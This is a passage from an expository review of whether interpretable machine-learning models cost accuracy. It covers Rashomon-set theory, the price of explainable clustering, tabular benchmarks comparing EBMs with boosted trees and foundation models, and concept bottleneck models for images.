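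Let L̂(f) be the average loss, or penalty for errors, of a model f on the training data, and let f̂ now be the model in F with the lowest such loss. For a chosen tolerance θ, the Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within θ of the best:

R̂set(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that this set takes up:

R̂ratio(F, θ) = V(R̂set(F, θ)) / V(F),

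where V measures volume or, for a finite class, counts models. Suppose a class has 1,000 models and the best gets 20% of training cases wrong. With a tolerance of five points, the Rashomon set contains all models with an error of 25% or less. If there are 30 of them, the ratio is 3%.

The argument from a large Rashomon set to simple accurate models has five steps:

1. Take a complex class F₂ and a simpler class F₁ inside it. F₂ might be all weighted sums of the inputs, and F₁ the scorecards that use a few whole-number points.
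2. Assume that simple models approximate good complex ones well. For every model f₂ in the Rashomon set of F₂, there must be a simple model f₁ at a distance of at most δ.
3. Assume that the loss is smooth, so that two models a small distance apart have similar losses. Formally, their losses may differ by at most K times the distance between them.
4. Pack the Rashomon set with as many separate balls of radius δ as it can hold. The centre of each ball is a good complex model, so each ball contains at least one simple model.
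5. If the set has room for B balls, it contains at least B simple models, and all of them have a training loss within θ of the best.

Smoothness and the simplicity of F₁ also limit how far the training loss of these models can stray from their loss on new cases.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that simple models approximate complex ones. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best one, and smoothness limits the neighbour's extra loss to Kδ. So if Kδ is small, there is at least one accurate simple model, even when the Rashomon set is small. A large set adds more simple models to choose from, but it doesn't help if all the simple models are far from it, a case that Semenova and colleagues illustrate. They also acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real problems.

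Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption for decision trees by pointing out that trees can approximate any function if they are deep enough, and that any boosted ensemble of trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But a tree that copies an ensemble exactly may have thousands of end points, too many for anyone to read. The defence works only if a shallow tree can come close to the ensemble's accuracy, which depends on the data.

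Semenova and colleagues also give a simpler, probabilistic version. Suppose 1% of 100,000 complex models are good. A random selection of 526 will then include at least one good model with a probability above 99%. If simple models were scattered randomly among complex ones, a modest number of them would be enough. Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial, and the ratios they measured were far smaller than 1%. Among decision trees of depth seven, even the ratios they counted as large were around 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that ratio, a random selection would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to be likely to include a good one. The case for simple models must therefore assume that they are well placed among the complex ones.

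The experiments used 52 public datasets, 38 for classification and 14 for regression. On the classification datasets, the researchers compared logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data. Whenever the ratio was large, all five methods performed within about five percentage points of one another and did about as well on new data as on the training data. The methods sometimes also performed alike when the ratio was small.

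All 52 datasets showed at least part of a pattern the paper calls the Rashomon curve. As the researchers allowed deeper trees, or polynomials of higher degree, the training error at first fell while the ratio stayed about the same. After a certain point, the error barely improved and the ratio dropped steeply because the extra complexity mostly added bad models.

These results support the theory, but only roughly. The tolerance was five percentage points, so a bank's models with 90%, 89% and 86% accuracy would all count as about equally good, though a lender with millions of customers could care a great deal about a difference of one point. The paper's practical advice is more modest and easier to defend. It recommends running several standard methods first and says that, if they perform alike, an interpretable model that does as well is worth searching for.

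### The argument from noise

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that large Rashomon sets are common in lending, medicine and criminal justice because outcomes there are noisy. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently because one loses a job. The paper cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

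The argument begins with the effect of noise on a model's measured error. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes, its error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of its loss, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

Higher variance makes it easier to pick the wrong model. In this example, the standard error of the error rate measured on 1,000 loans grows from about 0.95 to 1.39 percentage points. A model's apparent success then depends more on good luck with past loans, so its performance drops more between training and new data.

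An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the drop and choose a simpler class of model. The researchers simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets and using cross-validation, a standard method of repeated held-out testing, to choose the depth of a CART decision tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased.

Finally, simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. When trees may grow one level deeper, the number of bad trees increases faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this for decision trees under assumptions about the quality of the inputs and of the trees' end points, and they observed it for trees or linear models on 19 datasets. The analyst now has a class with a larger share of good models, and the earlier packing argument suggests that some of these may be even simpler.

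The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mainly on experiments rather than tight bounds. A simpler model also isn't necessarily interpretable. In one of their tests, noise reduced the optimal number of trees in a boosted ensemble, but an ensemble that shrinks from 500 trees to 100 is still a black box. The effect of noise on model choice also weakens as data accumulates. In the example above, 100,000 loans would reduce the standard error to about 0.14 points, giving the analyst less reason to choose a simpler model.

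Rudin uses the noise argument to limit the claim of no trade-off to problems with noisy outcomes, such as predicting default. The claim does not extend in the same way to recognising a chair in a photograph, where the image determines the answer and very complex neural networks have the advantage. She describes a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But engineers could read the logistic model, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

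That story suggests that an understandable model may help people correct errors in the data. The error decomposition and the Rashomon theorems leave out this benefit because they treat the dataset as fixed. But the story comes from a single project, and experts also have other ways to find such errors.

Noise alone does not remove the trade-off. Suppose an outcome depends on whether an odd number of 20 random yes-or-no inputs are "yes", and chance then flips 10% of the outcomes. A model that counts the "yes" inputs is right 90% of the time, but any decision tree that checks fewer than 20 inputs before it predicts is right only half the time, because a single unchecked input can reverse the outcome. When Rudin sets out the theory, she also requires that simple models be able to represent the complex ones well enough, but she omits this condition when she concludes that the trade-off "does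 not exist in the presence of noisy outcomes".

Loan defaults probably don't follow an odd-or-even rule, and Hoadley's scorecard and the FICO results suggest that simple models approximate credit risk well. But only experiments can establish this about credit data, since it doesn't follow from the data being noisy.

### When interpretability has a provable price

Even if an accurate interpretable model exists, finding it can be much harder than finding a black box. Dziugaite and colleagues give a textbook example. Consider rules of the form "approve if A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "has a job, owns a home and has no missed payments". Computer scientists have proved that, even when some rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no efficient algorithm can always find a good one unless RP = NP, which most of them think is false.

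The problem becomes easy if the rule can be written in a longer form. Any such rule is equivalent to a list of three-part clauses, each of the form "u or v or w", all of which must hold. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 40³ = 64,000 possible clauses, and a simple algorithm can learn which to keep. The long version can be as accurate as the short one, but few people could follow it. Learning it also takes more data, because the number of cases the standard bound requires grows with the cube of the number of inputs instead of in proportion to it. In this example, requiring a readable rule doesn't reduce accuracy in principle, but finding that rule can take a prohibitive amount of computing in the worst case.

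Real problems are often easier to solve than the worst case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that GOSDT, the program that found the FICO tree, produced much smaller trees than the usual algorithm but took up to 100 times as long. If the usual algorithm takes a few seconds, GOSDT would take at most a few minutes, which is acceptable for a bank that builds a new model once a year. The extra time matters more for large tables with many inputs, or for a company that retrains its models every hour.

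Clustering provides the clearest proof that making a model interpretable can reduce its quality. A clustering algorithm sorts cases into groups without any outcome to predict. A bank might sort its customers into k groups and represent each group by a typical customer, or centre. K-medians clustering minimises the total distance from the customers to their centres, while k-means minimises the total squared distance. The best groups usually have slanted boundaries that combine all the inputs.

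An explainable clustering must instead come from a tree with k end points, one per group, in which each question compares a single input with a threshold, such as "is income above €40,000?". The price of explainability is the cost of the best such clustering divided by the cost of the best unrestricted one, on the worst possible dataset. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for k-medians the price is at most

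1 + H(k−1), where H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1).

For five groups the limit is about 3.1, for ten about 3.8 and for 100 about 6.2. They also constructed datasets on which every explainable clustering has an objective value about ln k times the optimum, where k is the number of groups. The upper limit also grows like ln k, so nobody can lower it much for large k.

The simple algorithm behind the upper limit starts from a good ordinary clustering and makes random cuts until every centre has its own end point. It uses only cuts that separate at least two centres. A customer is worse off if a cut separates them from their own centre.

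The formula comes from a case with one near centre, at distance d from a customer, and k − 1 far ones, each at distance D in a different direction. While j far centres remain, the next cut removes the near one with probability about d/(jD). If that happens, the customer ends up at distance D, so this risk adds about d/j to their expected distance. Summing this over j from 1 to k − 1 gives d × H(k−1), and the original distance d accounts for the 1 in the formula. Gupta and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse for this algorithm.

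k-means squares distances, so a misplaced customer adds much more to the error. In the worst case, requiring an interpretable clustering multiplies the error by a factor at least proportional to k, the number of groups, and at most proportional to k ln ln k. These bounds are close, since ln ln k is still below 2 for 1,000 groups. *SpEx* (2025) cites the same upper bound as the best known, and *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) still gives it while extending the analysis to higher powers of distance. For errors based on the p-th power, with p above 2, the new upper bound is proportional to k^(p−1) ln ln k. A lower bound proportional to k^(p−1) is still a conjecture.

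On the worst datasets, more data and better algorithms cannot close this gap, because it is between the best tree and the best clustering. The best tree is also hard to find. Gupta and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best explainable clustering. A dataset may therefore have a good explainable clustering that nobody can find efficiently.

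Still, the result is weak evidence about a typical loan model, because it concerns the worst-case dataset. Gupta and colleagues note that practical datasets often do have good explainable clusterings. The result also depends on a strict definition of "explainable". *SpEx* describes work with a richer kind of tree that can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly. Such trees are arguably harder to explain, so readers would need more effort to understand the clustering.

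### Which assumptions decide the matter

How closely a simple model can imitate another classifier depends mainly on the questions it is built from. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) studied when a small decision tree can do this. They proved that, for a fixed family of simple yes-or-no questions, only three outcomes are possible. Some classifiers cannot be closely imitated by any tree built from those questions. Others can be imitated as closely as desired, but with no general limit on how deep the tree must be. For the rest, a tree of one fixed depth is enough, whatever the data and however close the imitation must be.

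Suppose a classifier approves every applicant whose income and debts place them inside a circle on a chart. A decision tree that splits only on income cannot reproduce these decisions, because it treats applicants with the same income alike even when their debts differ. A tree that can split along any straight line across the chart can approximate the circle as closely as required, but it needs more lines as applicants get closer to the circle's edge. If a band around the edge contains no applicants, a polygon with a fixed number of sides fits inside the band and classifies everyone correctly.

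The theorem makes precise the question of whether an accurate tree of fixed depth exists, but that depth may be far greater than a person can follow. Bressan and colleagues also leave out how much data and computing it takes to find the tree, so a favourable answer shows only that the tree exists.

Two papers from June 2026 reach opposite conclusions largely because they define interpretability differently. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) holds that interpretability brings a "fundamental" loss of expressivity, meaning the range of functions a model can represent. A formula that a physicist chose in advance is easy to understand but can represent only certain functions, while a large neural network can represent almost any. This is the inequality between S and F again, which shows that the interpretable class is smaller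 but not that the lost functions were needed. The paper recommends using the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough.

Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, calls the trade-off "an artefact of model design". He defines interpretability through a set of formal symmetries and argues that a model can satisfy them and still be fully expressive. On that definition, S can be as expressive as F, and the approximation gap disappears. He also reports language models that match opaque ones of the same kind. But the usefulness of this result depends on the definition, because a model could satisfy every formal condition and still be too large for a loan officer to follow. Only tests with people can show whether that happens.

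A small model class has the advantage when outcomes are noisy and cases are few, because estimation error dominates. When data are plentiful, the result depends on the approximation gap, even if outcomes are noisy. It also depends on how much lost accuracy is tolerated, since many trade-offs that appear at a tolerance of half a point disappear at five points.

Some designs use an interpretable model for some people and a black box for others. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies trees that predict the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a black box. As the tree passes on more cases, accuracy rises and fewer people get a prediction that anyone can follow. The paper bounds how far its method can fall short of the best possible trade-off curve between expected error and the share of cases passed on. The bound is much tighter if some tree can do well without passing on any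 cases.

Suppose a bank uses a decision tree for 80% of applicants, with an error of 8%, and a black box for the 20% who are harder to judge, with an error of 20%. The overall error is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 20% = 10.4%. If the tree would misjudge 30% of the harder cases, using it for everyone would raise the overall error to 12.4%. Adding the black box therefore lowers the error by two percentage points, and the bank can still explain most of its decisions exactly. But the bank is most likely to misjudge the applicants it sends to the black box, so they have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

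## How large is the accuracy gap on tabular data?

In tests on several hundred tables, a good interpretable model's accuracy was about one percentage point lower than that of boosted trees, the usual black box for such data, and three to four points lower than that of a recent tabular foundation model. The gap varies widely between datasets. It almost disappears on several credit datasets, but on some physical measurements the best black box's errors are little more than half as large as the interpretable model's.

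### How GAMs and EBMs make a prediction

Most of these tests use generalized additive models (GAMs), which learn one curve per input. To score a loan application, the bank finds the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights to a constant b:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, a fixed formula turns the score into a probability: 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

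The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern GAM that builds each curve from many small decision trees. The training program takes each input in turn, fits a small tree that uses only that input, and adds a fraction of the tree's correction to the input's curve. After many rounds, the trees for an input add up to a curve whose shape nobody had to specify in advance. The program then adds a few terms that each depend on two inputs. People can inspect the curves as line plots and the pairwise terms as heatmaps, as *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes.

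Suppose a bank's EBM gives one applicant these (invented) values:

| Term | Applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.0 |
| Income | €30,000 | +0.3 |
| Debts | €2,000 | −0.4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +0.9 |
| Income and missed payments together | €30,000 and 2 | +0.2 |
| Score | | −1.0 |

The estimated risk of default is 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27%. If the curve for missed payments is at −0.3 for someone with none, and the pairwise term is then zero, the score falls to −2.4 and the risk to about 8%. The loan officer can therefore tell the applicant exactly how much the two missed payments raised the estimated risk.

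Because it is additive, an EBM with pairwise terms can only approximate a risk that depends on a particular combination of job, region and loan purpose. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose performance when such higher-order combinations dominate but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially on small datasets.

### Studies that find little or no gap

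Evidence that simple models do well is older than the EBM. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a comparison of simple and complex models that the statistician David Hand made more than 15 years earlier on a widely used collection of datasets. The simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of the complex ones. If predictive power means the reduction in error, a simple model with 90% of a complex model's power would cut the error rate from 30% to 21% where the complex model cut it to 20%. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, claims more broadly that most algorithms have similar accuracy on tabular data.

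In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven modern GAMs with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 model runs to search widely for good settings for each model. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data.

A strict trade-off would mean that a bank always loses accuracy when it chooses a more interpretable model. A few datasets on which a GAM matches the black boxes are enough to refute that, but GAMs could still be slightly less accurate on most datasets.

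*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is a much larger study, with 16 interpretable methods, 216 datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. On the 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, the methods formed a stable ranking. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, ranked highest. The researchers could also use a dataset's characteristics to predict which method would do better. On the 79 classification datasets, where the model predicts one of two classes, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in choosing a method. A bank that predicts default should therefore try several interpretable models, since neither an EBM nor a small decision tree is a safe choice in advance.

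The "interpretability tax" in the study is the extra training time that programs such as GOSDT need, not a loss of accuracy. The study cannot measure the accuracy gap because all 16 methods it compares count as interpretable. It includes none of the usual black boxes, such as boosted trees or neural networks.

### How often EBMs lose

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) included both kinds of model in *TabArena*. They kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined from earlier benchmarks, mainly removing duplicates, artificial data and tables that never came from a real prediction task. They then ran 16 models on the remaining datasets, with up to 201 settings per model.

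They ranked the models by Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. Two models "play" each other on a dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. The ratings summarise all these results, so that a model with a lead of d points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons. A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. Erickson and colleagues set a random forest with default settings at 1000.

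In June 2025, the best EBM entry had a rating of 1292. The best model overall, a neural network called RealMLP, had a rating of 1569. This 277-point lead means RealMLP should beat the EBM in about 83% of comparisons. LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees, had a rating of 1532 and should beat the EBM in about 80%.

The comparison was reasonably fair to the EBM. Its developers supplied the range of settings to try, and its training runs were exempt from the other models' one-hour limit, but one of the benchmark's authors also helped create RealMLP. The best EBM entry is an average of several EBMs. That average is still a sum of curves that people can plot only if it combines the models' scores rather than their probabilities, because the formula that converts scores to probabilities is nonlinear. The EBM entry that used only the best single setting was rated 1236.

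Careful tuning mattered at least as much as the type of model. With default settings, LightGBM was rated 1206, below the best EBM. Tuning and averaging raised its rating by 326 points, which put it 240 points above the EBM. A bank that replaces a well-tuned EBM with an untuned black box may lose accuracy as well as interpretability.

### How much EBMs lose by

An Elo rating counts a win by a hair the same as a win by a mile. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report "improvability", which measures how much lower the best model's error is on the same dataset:

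improvability = (model's error − best error) / model's error × 100%.

For two-class classification, the error is 1 minus the AUC. For regression, it is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of the model's mistakes. The average improvability of the best EBM was 14.4%, compared with 6.4% for RealMLP, 14.9% for the best random forest and 30.6% for the best linear model. By this measure, the EBM closed on average about half of the gap between the linear model and whichever model was best on each dataset.

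The average combines very different cases. For six of the datasets, the table compares tuned and averaged linear models and EBMs with the best single model. The last column is calculated from the rounded scores.

| Prediction | Measure | Linear | EBM | Best single model | EBM's improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on credit cards | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 2% |
| Borrowers' payment problems | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 1% |
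| Readmission of diabetes patients | AUC | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 2% |
| Airline customers' satisfaction | AUC | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 64% |
| Diamond prices | RMSE | 1,144 | 612 | 510 | 17% |
| Noise from an aircraft wing | RMSE | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 44% |

The EBM loses all six comparisons, and the Elo rating counts the losses equally. On the credit card data, out of 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the best model puts about four more in the right order than the EBM does. On the aircraft wing data, the best model's typical error is lower than the EBM's by almost half.

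Improvability exaggerates differences when every good model is nearly perfect. On the airline data, the EBM puts 14 in 1,000 pairs in the wrong order and the best model puts 5, so a difference of less than one point of AUC becomes an improvability of 64%. The measure also compares each model with whichever competitor did best on that dataset, and no single model is best on every dataset.

Average accuracy avoids these problems, but it can hide frequent small losses. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tests EBMs, boosted trees and other models on four collections of classification datasets. CatBoost had the best average of the three boosted-tree methods in all four collections. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model.

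| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

When results are weighted by the number of datasets, the EBM is 1.1 points behind CatBoost and 3.5 points behind TabICLv2. Logistic regression is 8.5 points behind TabICLv2. So an interpretable model that can fit nonlinear relationships can provide most of the accuracy that people associate with black boxes.

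These figures all come from models trained on small samples of at most 1,600 rows. More data would reduce estimation error, which could help the complex models more than the simple ones. It could also reduce TabICLv2's advantage from pretraining.

On the TabArena classification datasets, CatBoost's average accuracy is only 0.1 points higher than the EBM's. But in the benchmark's October 2026 Elo ratings for classification, the best CatBoost entry leads the best EBM entry by 98 points and should win about 64% of comparisons. The two tests use much the same data but differ in their sample sizes and in what they count as an error. Both results can be true if CatBoost wins more often, usually by a little, and the EBM sometimes wins by enough to keep the averages close. This explanation is also compatible with Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion.

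### Tabular foundation models

Since June 2025, tabular foundation models have become the strongest black boxes. Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks learn each table from scratch, whereas a tabular foundation model first learns from a very large number of tables how inputs and outcomes tend to be related. A bank, for example, can then give it past loans with their outcomes and a new application, and the model makes a prediction in one pass without retraining.

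Many of these models learn from artificial tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates them. For each table, the program draws a random network of causes and effects and computes each quantity from its causes with a randomly chosen function. It then uses some of the quantities as columns, one of which is the outcome to predict. The TabAbax model has about 29 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model but still far too many for anyone to follow.

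Cheng and colleagues also reproduce TabArena's full ratings from October 2026, when it had 99 entries. Foundation models took the top 20 places. The best EBM was 58th, with a rating of 1254. Its average improvability had grown from 14.4% to 20.6%, largely because the best available models had improved.

The results differ between classification and regression:

| Model | Elo, classification | Improvability, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, regression |
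|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1920 | 5.7% | 2395 | 0.7% |
| LightGBM, best entry | 1416 | 19.3% | 1515 | 10.6% |
| EBM, best entry | 1302 | 22.1% | 1150 | 16.4% |

LightGBM should beat the EBM in about 66% of comparisons on classification and 89% on regression. Kumo-Tabular, the foundation model with the highest overall rating, is far ahead of both. On classification, LightGBM's improvability is about three points lower than the EBM's, while Kumo-Tabular's is more than 16 points lower. A bank that uses boosted trees today therefore gives up much more accuracy by not using a foundation model than it would by switching to an EBM.

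Foundation models have a smaller lead on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets. Some of these datasets require a model to predict later cases from earlier ones, as lenders routinely do, or to predict cases from groups it has not seen. Kumo-Tabular should beat the best LightGBM entry in about 82% of comparisons on BeyondArena's classification datasets, compared with 95% on TabArena's.

The BeyondArena table in Cheng and colleagues' report includes linear models but no EBM. On the 98 classification datasets, the best linear entry has a rating of 949 and the best random forest 962, which is practically a tie. Random forests were Breiman's main example of the accuracy that a complicated model could provide. The linear models lose by more when they lose, with an improvability of 31.0% against 27.6%. But they also come near the top more often, which gives them a better score on an average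 that rewards high places. Linear models are a poor default, but they are worth trying because they take little effort and are among the best on some tables.

### Does the gap disappear when outcomes are noisy?

Rudin limits her claim of no trade-off to problems with noisy outcomes, so a large gap on the aircraft noise data does not contradict it. Credit data are a better test. On the credit card data, the neural network TabM and the foundation model TabICL tied for the highest AUC, 0.004 above the EBM. On a well-known German dataset of 1,000 loans, TabM led the EBM by 0.008, but results there varied by about 0.02 between test samples. On a dataset for predicting whether somebody is a good customer, an EBM with default settings had the highest AUC, 0.751.

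These results support a slightly weaker version of Rudin's claim. Neural networks do have an advantage on noisy credit data, but it is too small for many lenders to notice.

The largest gaps are mostly on data with little noise. Physics largely determines how loud a wing is, and several models reach an AUC of 0.995 on the airline customer data. These datasets also differ from the credit data in other ways. On data about Amazon employees' requests for access to computer systems, CatBoost had an AUC of 0.883 and the EBM 0.842. Logistic regression, a simpler model, reached 0.851, so the EBM's simplicity can't fully explain its lower score. All the inputs in that dataset are categories, which CatBoost probably handles better than the EBM does.

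The scores for individual datasets date from June 2025 and do not cover the newest foundation models. TabPFN-3 led on every ranking measure in the credit study, which suggests that such models have some advantage in lending too. Cheng and colleagues warn that their own model, TabAbax, may perform worse on real tables with weak signals, because their program discards artificial tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict.

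### Attempts to close the gap

Some researchers try to keep a foundation model's accuracy while making the final step of the prediction readable. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum's own method, TICL³, does so with weighted sums. In a bank, it would work as follows:

1. The foundation model TabICLv2 estimates the risk of each past loan without seeing that loan's outcome.
2. The program fits one weighted sum of the inputs to these estimates. This shared rule applies to every applicant.
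3. For a new applicant, TabICLv2 picks out the 400 past loans that it represents as most similar.
4. The program fits a second weighted sum to the errors that the shared rule makes on those 400 loans, and gives the most similar loans the most influence.
5. It adds the two sets of weights and applies the result to the applicant.

The weights produce the score directly, rather than explaining a prediction made by TabICLv2 after the fact. Over 386 evaluations on the four collections, TICL³ was on average 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them. It was also about 2.4 points more accurate than the EBM.

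Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the weights explain. The weights do not show how an input affected the choice of the 400 loans or the size of the weights. An applicant's age could have a weight of zero and still change the result by changing which past loans count as similar. The weights also explain the score before the program converts it into a probability. A small change in an application can replace some of the 400 loans, so two nearly identical applicants may get noticeably different explanations.

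On ten of the datasets, the shared rule alone was right 76.1% of the time, and the hidden correction from similar cases raised this to 89.9%. A bank could print the shared rule and give it to every applicant, but it couldn't do the same with the correction, which has no fixed set of rules. An EBM, by contrast, uses the same set of curves for everybody.

The researchers also created four artificial tasks in which they knew which inputs determined each outcome. TICL³ identified those inputs with an average F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the EBM. A score of 1 would mean finding all the right inputs and no wrong ones. So even the weights that actually produce a model's score are an unreliable guide to what causes the outcome.

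KernelICL uses a foundation model to measure how similar each past case is to the new one, then bases its prediction on the outcomes of the similar cases. A loan officer could see which past borrowers determined the result, but not how much weight income or missed payments carried. In Eisenberg and colleagues' tests, the better of two versions was about 2.4 points less accurate than TabICLv2. Both methods reduce the accuracy gap by making less of the process readable, so a bank that needs to inspect the whole model would still have to accept an EBM's larger gap.

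### When reading a model exposes a problem in the data

All these comparisons take the data as given, but the best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a case in which the data were misleading. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a GAM with pairwise terms that they had trained to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The dataset, which *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) also uses, has 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died.

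The model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors could explain why. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment saved many of them. The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would have put them in danger.

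Because the effect of asthma was a separate term, the researchers could see it and correct it. In an earlier project on the same problem, a neural network predicted best, but the team decided not to use it on patients. A separate system that learned readable rules had found the asthma pattern, and nobody could tell what other similar patterns the network had learned.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the problem. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated asthma as protective would score better than one a doctor had corrected. Part of a black box's measured advantage over the corrected interpretable model would therefore come from an error that the hospital wants to remove.

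Readable models can also help people find errors in their data. In Rudin's manhole project, engineers' comments on such a model led the team to make corrections. *Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that most benchmarks cannot measure this benefit, because their data and measure of success stay the same after somebody has looked at a model. Cheng and colleagues warn that in foundation models, by contrast, wrong labels among the examples can "silently degrade" predictions.

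People can read a model and still miss such errors. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* shows that different GAM algorithms can reveal different patterns in the same data, so a problem visible in one model's curves may be missing from another's. The reader must also know enough about the subject to find a curve suspicious. The asthma term stood out because doctors know that asthma is bad for the lungs, but a false pattern that looked medically plausible could have gone unnoticed.

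## Does interpretability cost performance in image and language models?

On images and text, scorecards, small trees and GAMs cannot match the performance of neural networks, so the relevant comparison is between an ordinary network and one designed to be easier to follow. In image classification, well-known readable designs have been up to about four percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. OpenAI researchers estimate that their most readable language models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. Some researchers now argue that ordinary networks are already fairly readable, which would mean that interpretability requires little loss of performance, but a network with readable parts can still be far too large for a person to follow.

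### Why pixels and words differ from columns

In a loan table, the column for missed payments means the same thing in every row. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that swapping two columns also loses no information. But much of the meaning of pixels and words comes from their position, so a model that treats each input separately can do well on tables and badly on photographs.

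A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is stored as 150,528 numbers. A GAM would need a curve for each number, but no single number indicates whether the photograph shows a chair. If the camera moves slightly, almost all the numbers change while the chair stays the same. An EBM could add terms for some of the more than 11 billion possible pairs, but would still miss a chair leg that spans hundreds of pixels. Decision trees have the same difficulty because each split uses only one input. A single word means more than a single pixel, but "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and its position affects what it negates.

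Neural networks learn their own intermediate features. In an image network, early layers typically respond to edges, and later ones to parts and whole objects. To understand such a network, people have to interpret these learned features rather than data columns that somebody named in advance.

Image labels are also nearly certain, which favours complex networks, and Rudin groups language with images. This is reasonable for labelling a document's topic, but less so for predicting the next word, since many words could follow "the bank approved the". Complex networks dominate next-word prediction too, so near-certainty cannot fully explain their success.

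### Predicting from concepts or examples

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. In bird identification, for example, a neural network first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "red wings" or "curved beak". A simple model, often a weighted sum, then predicts the species from those scores alone. If the network wrongly scores the beak as straight, a birdwatcher can correct the score and get a new prediction, so the design gives the user some control as well as an explanation.

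In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues compared these models with ordinary networks. On photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts, their best bottleneck model was about 80% accurate, compared with about 82.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, the bottleneck model's typical error was slightly smaller than the ordinary network's. Using concepts seems to reduce accuracy least where experts already know what to look for.

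Training a concept bottleneck model usually requires people to label every concept in the training images, which is expensive. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Das and colleagues instead used a language model to generate the concepts and a second model, trained on captioned images, to score each image for them. The resulting model was about 72% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, compared with 76% for an ordinary network.

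The network that scores the concepts is still a black box, and its scores can carry information beyond the named concept. A score of 0.83 instead of 0.80 for "red wings" might reflect the forest in the background, and the model can learn to use that difference in its weighted sum. Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of this hidden information, but it can lower accuracy because some of the measured performance depended on that information.

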